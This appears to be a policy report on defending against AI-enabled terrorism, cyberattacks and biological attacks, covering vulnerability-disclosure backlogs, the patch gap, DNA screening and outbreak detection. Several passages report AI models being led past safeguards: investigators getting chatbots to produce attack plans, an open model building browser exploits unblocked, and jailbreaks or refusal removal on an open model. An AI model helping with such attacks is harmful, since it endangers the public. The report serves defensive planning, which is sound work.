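Casper and his co-authors count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. By that threshold, two thousand break-ins costing $600,000 each would do $1.2 billion of damage, but none would count as major. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", so the lead should track total losses as well as watch for a single disaster.

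Ordinary bombs and shootings deserve some attention too. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years ago. It also cites a November finding by the Government Accountability Office, the American government's auditor, whose investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for attacks, including bombings in cities and strikes on the power grid. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat such conventional threats about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. The lead probably doesn't need a separate programme for them, because ambulance, trauma and power plans help whatever weapon is used.

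### How preparation fails

The 2021 cyberattack on Ireland's health service shows the harm that unclear authority and missed warnings can do together. In March an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet, and antivirus software detected the attackers' tools on that computer later that month. The attackers still had access on 14 May, when they encrypted systems across the country and forced hospitals back to pen and paper. PwC's review found that no single senior person had been responsible for cybersecurity. Full recovery took about four months.

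Leaders can also ignore a warning because they expect a different enemy. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, key officials in the Bush administration were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted the threat from al-Qaeda, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. A partial remedy is to require a written answer to every serious warning within two days, stating either the action taken or the reason for taking none. Leaders can then easily see at the monthly review if unanswered warnings are accumulating.

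A lack of extra staff is easier to detect in advance. Suppose 40 hospitals each need a week's help from a specialist team to test their backups and paper procedures. Two teams would take 20 weeks, nearly the whole five months, and an attack in the second month would pull them away before they had reached most of the hospitals. Five teams would finish in eight weeks. The lead should therefore vet and contract people from universities, private companies and the reserves in the first month, before other regions are trying to hire them.

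People may not act on a danger even when they know about it and have the means to reduce it. Bernardi and colleagues note that countries took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its harms were widely understood. The monthly review should therefore count finished work, such as hospitals that have restored a system from backup, rather than plans written or meetings held. If that number hasn't risen for a month, the lead should immediately move staff or money, or ask the government to replace whoever is blocking the work.

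## Defending computer systems at short notice

To remove the danger from a software flaw, people have to find it, confirm that it is real, report it to the program's maintainers, write a fix, release it in an update, and install the update on every machine. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic wrote then that the limit on progress had become verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them.

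### Where repairs get stuck

Outsiders can measure only part of Glasswing. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own software without announcing who found them. For open-source software, whose code anyone can read, Anthropic publishes running totals. The figures for 2 November come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*:

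| Step | Anthropic's count |
|---|---|
| Find | 37,966 possible flaws |
| Confirm | Outside security firms checked 6,376 and found 6,009 to be real |
| Report | 5,087 reports to 680 projects |
| Fix | 629 fixes in the projects' code |
| Ship and install | No count |

The first bottleneck is confirming that the candidate bugs are real. Between late August and early November, Claude produced nearly 12,000 new candidates, while the outside firms checked 1,368. At that rate, the firms would need more than four years to check the candidates already waiting. In October Anthropic therefore launched OSS Scanner, which sends reports that no person has reviewed to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). According to Cornelißen, it has sent nearly 5,000 of these reports.

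This moves the checking to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. In May the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed findings and found one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later reports that curl has published, it rejected 19 and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still waiting, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Severity ratings don't help maintainers much in deciding which reports to open first, because nearly all the reports are marked urgent. In one analysis, Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

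Fixing the flaws is the second bottleneck. VulnCheck, a security firm, calls the results "a staggering failure" because Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's review counted another 4,866 that had reached maintainers. But Cornelißen points out that the 629 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard include those by maintainers who never answered the report. That number is better for judging safety, and it puts the share fixed at about 12 percent instead of 4.

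The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger's glossary as a repeat of another of its own findings. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also misreads the increase as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first.

Still, maintainers have fixed only 12 percent of the reported flaws. In May they had fixed 6 percent, or 97 of 1,596, according to figures that the security mailing list Openwall (2026) reproduced. Between the two counts, they fixed roughly 100 flaws a month while the number of reports grew by about 650 a month. At that pace, they would need almost four years to work through the reports now open, though some of these will turn out not to describe real flaws.

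After the May update, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The ledger partly addresses this complaint. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding before it reveals anything else, so anyone can check later that the company hasn't altered the finding. But outsiders can't yet judge the quality of the findings that remain hidden.

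Checking reports more thoroughly before sending them seems to help. Cornelißen's site runs its own small AI scanner, which has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with a reproducible proof, and he says 80 percent are now fixed. The scanner averaged 8 reports per project, compared with 7.5 for Anthropic, so the number of reports per project can't explain the difference in fix rates. The choice of projects might explain it, since a famous one like curl also gets reports from many other people.

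Repairs go fastest when the people who find a flaw also control the system. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes nine public bodies that spent a month using AI to search their own code. They found 407 weaknesses and fixed all the critical ones. The AI usage cost £13,000, or about £32 per weakness, not counting wages. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026).

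### Shorter deadlines

From January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days before publishing others, down from the usual 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If, for illustration, the chance of that were 10 percent a month, another model would find 27 percent of the flaws kept secret for three months and 10 percent of those kept secret for one month.

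A shorter deadline helps only if the fix is ready by then. If a volunteer needs two months to write one, a 30-day deadline would leave users exposed to a published flaw for a month. Anthropic makes exceptions for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard, doesn't apply the deadline to unreviewed reports, and includes a suggested patch where it can. It will also need to track how many flaws it publishes unfixed, because a rise in early 2027 would mean that 30 days is too short.

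### The patch gap

A fix can reveal the flaw it corrects. Open-source projects usually add a fix to their public code before they ship it to users, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the change. The patch gap is the time between when a fix becomes publicly visible and when it is installed on users' machines.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test of whether an open-weight model could exploit this gap. The team, at Epoch AI, gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each new version of Firefox came out. The model built a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack used about $1,000 of computing and was finished within the 48-hour limit, the fastest in 12 hours. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work.

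The low price excludes set-up and early trials, which brought the team's total spending on Firefox to over $100,000. A criminal group would have to do some of the same work once, but could then attack each new version cheaply. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it on 27 October after the team reported it, so the next attack should be harder.

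Spending around $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser brought no success. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might have worked.

Closed models could already turn software fixes into working exploits. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview did so for 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft keeps private. With GLM-5.3, anyone who can rent the hardware can do the same for Firefox, and keeping source code secret may not protect other companies for long.

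Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week. To see how much that helps, suppose fixes become public at random moments between releases, an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, and L days pass between releases. A user who installs an update d days after its release, where d is at least two, is exposed on average for

L/2 + d − 2 days.

For someone who installs the update immediately, the average is (L − 2)²/2L. The last row of the table shows what happens if the maker keeps the fix private until the update ships.

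| Release | Installed at once | After 3 days | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every four weeks | 12.1 days | 15 days | 26 days |
| Every week | 1.8 days | 4.5 days | 15.5 days |
| Fix stays private until release | 0 days | 1 day | 12 days |

Moving from monthly to weekly releases makes each fix available to users about ten days sooner. But a company on weekly releases that takes two weeks to install updates is still exposed slightly longer than a company on monthly releases that installs them within three days. Weekly releases also mean that an attacker who always wants a working exploit for the current version has to build 52 a year instead of 13, which raises the annual cost from $13,000 to $52,000.

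Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. The drawback for an open-source project is that fewer volunteers can check a private fix for mistakes.

### Autumn 2026

In late October, maintainers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws, including ones in PHP and the code-hosting software GitLab, that people began to call the period "Black October". Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency response teams were strained, and thinks the strain looks like a sign that the system was working, since more people were now patching. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said on 3 November that maintainers of the Linux kernel had fixed over 1,000 flaws in a month. At that point experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming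 months, warns cyber chief*).

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements can be reconciled because the attackers were mostly not using the newly found flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that they used software that security firms had built for authorised testing, which steers AI agents through a break-in. The agents search exhaustively for old mistakes, such as a forgotten access key, and can find in minutes ones that might have gone unnoticed for years. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks and thinks good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all of them.

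The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has also stayed near 1.4 percent, according to VulnCheck's figures in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). But the number of recorded flaws more than doubled, so the number exploited roughly doubled too. The share for 2026 could still rise, because some attackers take months to use a flaw. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. At the general rate, they would have exploited about six, but the numbers are too small to show that these flaws are less useful to criminals.

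Much of what happened that autumn had no known connection with open-weight models:

| Event | Model involved | Link to open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on six Firefox versions | GLM-5.3 | Clear, but researchers carried them out |
| Rise in attacks seen by the NCSC | Open models or illegally resold access | Partial, in unknown proportion |
| Critical PHP flaw | OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol | None known |
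| Glasswing's findings | Anthropic's closed Claude models | None |

Open models probably contributed to the rise the NCSC reported, which began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release. But resellers can also supply access to closed models, and there is no good basis for saying how much open models contributed. A major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October is weak evidence either way, because hackers were stealing from such firms long before AI could help.

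### Whether attackers or defenders gain

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on automated defences. An attacker's agent can fail a hundred times with little consequence, whereas a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a payroll system does real damage. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, is more hopeful about the longer run, in which defenders could use AI to strengthen systems, investigate alarms and respond to attacks. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

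Whether cheap flaw-finding helps defenders seems to depend on who has to make the repairs. It helped the British public bodies because they could search their own code, decide what mattered and fix it. It gave volunteers who maintain shared software more work than they could do. A small company that only installs other people's updates gains nothing until those updates arrive, and meanwhile attackers can read the fixes. So attackers probably had the advantage in late 2026 over organisations that were slow to update, while well-staffed software owners were improving their position.

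According to a commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, if attackers and defenders eventually have similar tools, the advantage is likely to shift to areas where people still add something, such as insider access and attacks on physical equipment. For example, a company that had found every flaw in its software could still be breached if an employee sold a password.

### What to do first

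An organisation with five months, or five weeks, should start with defences that work soon and don't depend on knowing which flaw comes next.

| Lead time | Defence | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Automatic updates | Machines still unpatched after three days |
| Days to weeks | Multi-factor login | Accounts that open with a password alone |
| Days to weeks | Removing exposed services | An outside scan finds a system nobody listed |
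| Weeks to months | Network separation | A visitor's laptop can reach the payroll server |
| Months | Paid maintainers, AI-assisted repair | Serious reports older than 30 days |
| Years | Safer languages, machine-checked proofs | New code in the old, unsafe languages |

Updates come first because the patch gap is now so dangerous. The NCSC also advises organisations to list the software components and cloud services they depend on, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. Without such a list, a company that reads about a critical PHP flaw must first find out whether it uses PHP.

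Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code or a physical key, so an attacker can't log in with a stolen password alone. Administrators' accounts should get it first. Physical keys are safer than codes, because a fake login page can trick somebody into typing a code.

Removing exposed services means switching off anything that is exposed to the internet without good reason, such as an old test server, a remote login that a supplier no longer needs, or an access key left in public code. This mostly takes staff time. It also best suits the attacks the NCSC described, because an agent that searches everything will find whatever the organisation has forgotten.

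Network separation limits what an intruder can reach from the first machine. Suppose an AI agent gets past any one barrier 80 percent of the time. With three barriers between a stolen laptop and the payroll system, it succeeds in 51 percent of attempts, and with six, in 26 percent. But an agent that makes ten independent attempts against six barriers has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Barriers are therefore much more useful when somebody is watching for failed attempts. The NCSC says current attack tools are easy to detect, so an alarm on a decoy account that no employee uses is cheap and effective, at least until attackers build tools that are harder to detect.

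### When to delay an update

Rushed updates can also do harm. A faulty update can stop the system it was meant to protect, as apparently happened at the NSA in November. An incomplete fix leaves the flaw open and points attackers to it.

A company can decide how long to test an urgent update by comparing the expected losses from delaying it with those from installing a faulty one. Suppose each day without the update carries a 0.05 percent chance of a break-in costing $4 million, an expected loss of $2,000 a day. Suppose also that one urgent update in 100 causes an outage costing $500,000, an expected loss of $5,000 per update. A one-day trial on a few machines that catches 80 percent of bad updates saves $4,000 and costs $2,000 in extra exposure. A week's trial that catches 95 percent saves $4,750 but costs $14,000, so the company should stop after a day. If attackers are already using the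 flaw, the daily risk may be many times higher, and even one day is too long.

The company should also install updates in stages, starting with machines it can do without for a few hours. If, over several months, updates cause more lost working days than break-ins do, the company is probably installing them too quickly.

### Repairs that take months or years

Paying maintainers would help reduce the backlog of security reports waiting to be checked and fixed. About 4,460 of Anthropic's reports were open in November. If checking, fixing and testing takes 20 hours per report, clearing them would take about 89,000 hours, or a year's work for 56 people. At $150,000 each, that would cost $8.4 million, which is twice what Anthropic gave to open-source foundations in April but less than a tenth of the credits it offered for Glasswing's use of the model. However, few people know each program well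 enough to do this work. Paying an existing volunteer to work full-time is quicker than training somebody new, so funders should start with existing volunteers.

AI can do some of this work. OSS Scanner is free for the projects it accepts, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the remaining bottleneck. A model saves the maintainer time if it suggests a fix along with a test showing that the fix works, but if it only describes a possible flaw, it mostly adds to the reports waiting to be checked. Funders should therefore count the fixes that reach users rather than the number of reports.

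Over several years, programmers can remove entire classes of flaw. Many serious flaws come from mistakes in handling memory, and languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in safer languages. They left most of the old code alone, so a company can start using safer languages without rewriting everything.

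A machine-checked proof goes further by showing mathematically that a program has a stated property, for example that no input can make it read memory it shouldn't. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much expert work. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 20 person-years. AI now writes many proofs much faster. A proof covers only the properties someone thought to state, so a program proven free of memory errors could still accept a stolen password. Essential shared components are the best place to start, because one proof then protects many organisations.

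### Equipment that nobody can patch

A hospital scanner or a controller in a water plant may run software whose maker has gone out of business, or need a new safety approval after every change. Some plants stop for maintenance only once a year. An update released at a random time then waits six months on average, longer than the interval between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Faster patching elsewhere can make this equipment less safe, because attackers can learn from each published fix about a flaw that the equipment still has.

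The owner has to protect such equipment by restricting access to it. The first step is to list every device and every connection to it, including the supplier's remote-support line, which people often forget. The owner can then cut unneeded connections and route the rest through a gateway that passes only a short list of expected commands. Where engineers only need to read measurements, a one-way link can send data out and let nothing in. A physical switch that blocks reprogramming also works well if staff don't leave it in the wrong position for convenience.

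Isolation usually fails because somebody takes a shortcut, such as connecting a laptop to both networks, or opening a remote connection for an afternoon's repair and leaving it on. The owner should regularly test that each device cannot be reached from an ordinary office computer. Each device also needs a replacement date and a budget, or the temporary protection will become permanent.

In October, Anthropic began a programme that gives 11 industrial security firms access to Claude. Time may be short; in *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed years of underinvestment for the weaknesses those attacks would exploit.

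### A warning with the details withheld

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They disclosed this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), but withheld which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses and exactly when. They had told the American government first and consulted it on what to publish. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Those standards are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

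Withholding details works better for a weakness in a cryptographic standard than for an ordinary software flaw. Attackers can study a software fix to learn what was wrong, but they learn nothing about the weakness in an old standard when a bank switches to a post-quantum one. Defenders can also act on a warning without knowing the details, because the replacement already exists.

While the flaws stay secret, a company can't tell which of its systems are affected, so it can't replace those first. Officials also gave mixed signals. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a joint notice by three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws...*, 2026). In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reads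 the companies' statement as strong evidence against an imminent collapse.

The two companies' actions are more informative than what they wrote. They brought their own switch to the new standards forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. If open-weight models lag here as they do in hacking, one could repeat the discovery 4 to 7 months after the announcement, between early April and early July, around the time the companies expect to finish. This estimate is very rough because the hacking lag is measured from a model's release, and these models are unreleased. Nobody has measured a lag for cryptographic discoveries, and a rival laboratory that knows a weakness exists may find it sooner.

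Most other organisations will take longer than Anthropic and OpenAI to switch encryption methods, so they should start with whatever must stay secret longest. An attacker can record encrypted medical or diplomatic messages today and read them once a way to break the encryption becomes available, and switching later won't protect those copies. Each organisation also has to turn off the old methods once the new one is in place. If its servers keep accepting them to support older devices, an attacker may be able to force a connection to use a weaker method.

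## Defending against biological attack at short notice

An AI model can explain a biology paper, suggest why an experiment failed and help to plan the next one. But a would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill, which the model can't supply. Governments and companies can therefore stop some attacks at points that have no equivalent in software, such as the sale of synthetic DNA. If an attack gets through, the fastest defences are those that work against almost any airborne disease, such as respirators and cleaner air.

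### How much models help novices

The best evidence comes from a trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resemble the work of making a virus, but they used harmless stand-ins. Half the participants could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters on dangerous biology. The only teaching was safety training and a short course on using AI.

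Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the three core tasks. So few finished that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it 2.6-fold. People with AI tended to get further before they failed. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

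Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later went through the participants' chat logs and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that, for one task, only 29 people in the AI group had started with a plan that could work, not the 56 implied by the original count. Twelve then succeeded at the bench, so the success rate there may have been as high as 41 percent rather than 21 percent. The original count had made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle, but the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

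The 41 percent figure is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. Better advice also wouldn't necessarily help more novices finish. Someone would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out.

Studies done entirely on computers can't replace a hands-on trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people without a scientific background to answer written questions and 47 people with a scientific background to do programming tasks. That design can measure whether a model helps people answer hard questions, but not whether they could do the laboratory work.

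Even the newest models have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents' responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't, so this weakness probably protects against novices more than against trained people. A company produced the benchmark, and a laboratory's decision isn't always the only good one.

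There is less evidence about open-weight models. GLM-5.2 was more willing than American models to answer CAISI's sensitive biology questions, but publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. This is mildly reassuring about people who rely on prompts alone, but not about people who can remove the model's refusals.

### The argument about practical skill

Sceptics say that amateurs will keep failing to make biological weapons, even with a model's help, because they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. They have a good case. Aum Shinrikyo had money and followers and still failed to make an anthrax weapon. Most of the novices in the 2025 trial failed at harmless tasks that stop well short of making a weapon, even though they had a working laboratory and the right materials and didn't have to hide what they were doing.

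Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that some misuse would require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial partly supports them. Five people finished the core tasks without AI, in at most 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work. At that rate, 13 of every 200 novices would finish. Inexperience therefore stops most people but not everyone, so the risk depends a good deal on how many try.

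The trial's results also don't cover people with some training, such as a biology graduate who keeps making one mistake that a model could spot. Lack of skill is still a real barrier in late 2026, but it is the one that better models are most likely to lower. A government can't strengthen that barrier, but it can do something about materials.

### Where an attack can be stopped or limited

This table sorts the main defences by how soon they could start to help. The costs are rough estimates, and some are worked out below. The lead times assume that a government acts before every other country is ordering the same things.

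| Ready in | Defence | Coverage in late 2026 | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Voluntary checks by DNA sellers | Some sellers | Free software, plus staff time | Sellers can decline |
| Weeks | Portable air cleaners | Few public rooms | About £250 a room | Little help at close range |
| Weeks | Laboratory tests for a new disease | Many hospitals have the machines | Tens of pounds a test | Laboratories get overloaded |
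| Months | Customer checks by laboratory services and equipment sellers | Mostly each company's choice | Tens of pounds a customer | Equipment has many honest uses |
| Months | Reusable respirators | Mainly hospitals and industry | £63 a worker over ten years | Poor fit |
| Months | Sequencing of wastewater | Few sites | About $10 million a year for 50 sites | Misses small outbreaks |
| Months | Trials of existing drugs | Strong in a few countries | Low per patient | No existing drug may work |
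| Years | Screening laws for all DNA sellers | None in the US, UK or EU | Modest | Sellers abroad |
| Years | Built-in ventilation and ultraviolet light | Mostly some hospitals | Billions | Slow to install |
| About a year or more | New vaccines | Stocks for a few known diseases | Billions | Arrive after the first wave |

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from companies. Companies that screen their orders use software to compare each one with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they also check who the customer is. If either check raises a concern, a person reviews the order before it ships.

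AI design tools have made screening harder because they can rewrite a dangerous protein so that it no longer looks like the original. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening tools that their makers had recently updated to detect such rewritten proteins. Two reliably detected the rewritten sequences, even in small pieces, and further upgrades improved the other two. The current tools therefore work fairly well, but Horvitz still calls for new methods because the design tools will keep improving.

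On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers. The standards agency NIST will test the screening software, and the health department will publish the list of suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that approved software hasn't cleared. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years.

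The policy takes full effect only in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays expert reactions from the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST has a lot to do quickly and may not get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back but doesn't require them to.

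Many of the companies that a wider law would bind support it. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June asking for mandatory screening. The manufacturers have a commercial reason, since sellers that screen orders now compete with sellers that don't. Both houses of Congress have bipartisan bills. NTI wants them merged and passed early in the next Congress, with binding rules a year later, so a law covering every seller is unlikely to apply before 2028.

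In Britain, screening is still voluntary under the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which is meant for everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in the country. By August ministers were considering a law that would require customer checks and reports of suspicious orders, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

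The European Union has no legal duty to screen either, though its proposed Biotech Act would create one. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimates the average yearly net benefit of three policies over ten years:

| Policy | Net benefit a year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU research funding | €1.1 billion |
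| Screening required of every seller | €4.6 billion |

The new American policy resembles the second option. If the proportions were similar in the United States, the policy would provide about a quarter of the benefit of a law that covered everyone.

The totals are much less certain than the ranking, because they depend on guesses about very rare disasters. Sentinel Bio, a funder that works to expand screening, helped pay for the study. A separate British analysis, cited in *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026), found £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent, compared with RAND's €6 for every €1. The costs are easier to estimate. RAND assumes €100 to check each flagged order, and some companies say that checking a customer costs them about $20.

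It is hard to say how many companies screen now, and publishing a list of those that don't would help attackers. According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to check both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also wants policies that leave an attacker unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

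A country's laws can't bind a foreign seller that never does business there. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread if foreign suppliers had to screen orders to sell in the American market. That seems more promising than waiting for a treaty, although a supplier might screen only its American orders.

### Laboratory services and equipment

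Some companies do laboratory work for customers who may never touch the materials. Such a company could ask much the same questions as a DNA seller, including who the customer is, what the work is for, and whether the customer's institution exists. An industry code for these checks could start within months. Many countries already restrict who may hold the most dangerous pathogens, but for ordinary services it is mostly up to the company whether to check customers.

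Checks on equipment would help less. Schools, breweries and hospitals buy many of the same machines an attacker would, so a seller would learn little from most orders. The effort is better spent on services and machines that make DNA.

### Export controls that hinder testing

American export controls are meant to keep knowledge about biological weapons from spreading, but they can also hinder people who test AI models for that knowledge. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of a British employee in California who receives test results from an American colleague. A licence can take a month or more, while developers try to finish their tests within weeks, so they may leave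 out foreign experts or test less.

The problem is smaller for civilian technology, because the Commerce Department's rules let specialists from 43 mostly Western countries and their allies see much of the biological information without a licence. The State Department's rules on military information have no such exception for biological agents. Bloomfield and colleagues don't name a test that a developer cancelled because of these rules, but OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the obstacles to safety testing. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models also showed that a licence rule can suddenly shut out foreign staff.

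Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the controls, which also give developers a reason to find out what their models might reveal. They want the two departments to issue guidance confirming that honest safety tests are legal, answer licence requests by a fixed deadline, and create narrow exceptions for approved testers. The government could publish the guidance within weeks at almost no cost. The exceptions would take longer and would need audits to prevent anyone from passing off other work as a safety test.

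### Noticing an outbreak early

If each case infects three others, and five days pass between rounds of infection, an outbreak grows 27-fold in 15 days. Noticing it 15 days earlier could therefore mean dealing with 1,000 cases instead of 27,000.

The quickest improvement is to have hospitals send samples from patients with unexplained severe pneumonia to a laboratory that can sequence all the genetic material in them. That can begin within weeks, but it detects an outbreak only after people are seriously ill. Testing wastewater can give earlier warning, because infected people may shed a virus before they see a doctor, or without ever seeing one. Most wastewater programmes look for known diseases. Finding something new requires sequencing everything in the sample, which is more expensive. At an assumed $2,000 a sample, testing 50 sites twice a week would cost about $10.4 million a year.

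Large improvements in a detection system's sensitivity add relatively little warning time. If one system detects an outbreak at 10,000 infections and another at 1,000, the second gives only about ten and a half days' more warning, because cases grow tenfold in about two rounds of infection.

Air sensors have a poor record. The American BioWatch programme put air collectors in more than 30 cities to detect a few known agents. By 2014 it had raised 149 alarms, none of which turned out to be an attack. Officials who get many false alarms may hesitate when a real one comes, so they should decide beforehand which second test would confirm an alarm.

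The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) that the American system's structure leaves it unable to detect and respond to certain kinds of threat. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues treat Covid-19 as a stress test of biological monitoring and call for systems that run continuously, not only after an outbreak begins. Britain adopted a new approach to biological surveillance in July, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026).

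### How much transmission has to fall

An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person. If each case now infects three, transmission has to fall by more than two thirds. Hardly any single measure can do that, so a government has to combine several. The percentages below are illustrative.

| Measures in use | New infections per case |
|---|---|
| None | 3.00 |
| Cleaner indoor air (30% less transmission) | 2.10 |
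| Also respirators and good masks in public (40% less) | 1.26 |
| Also quick tests and isolation (25% less) | 0.95 |
| Also fewer meetings and events (30% less) | 0.66 |

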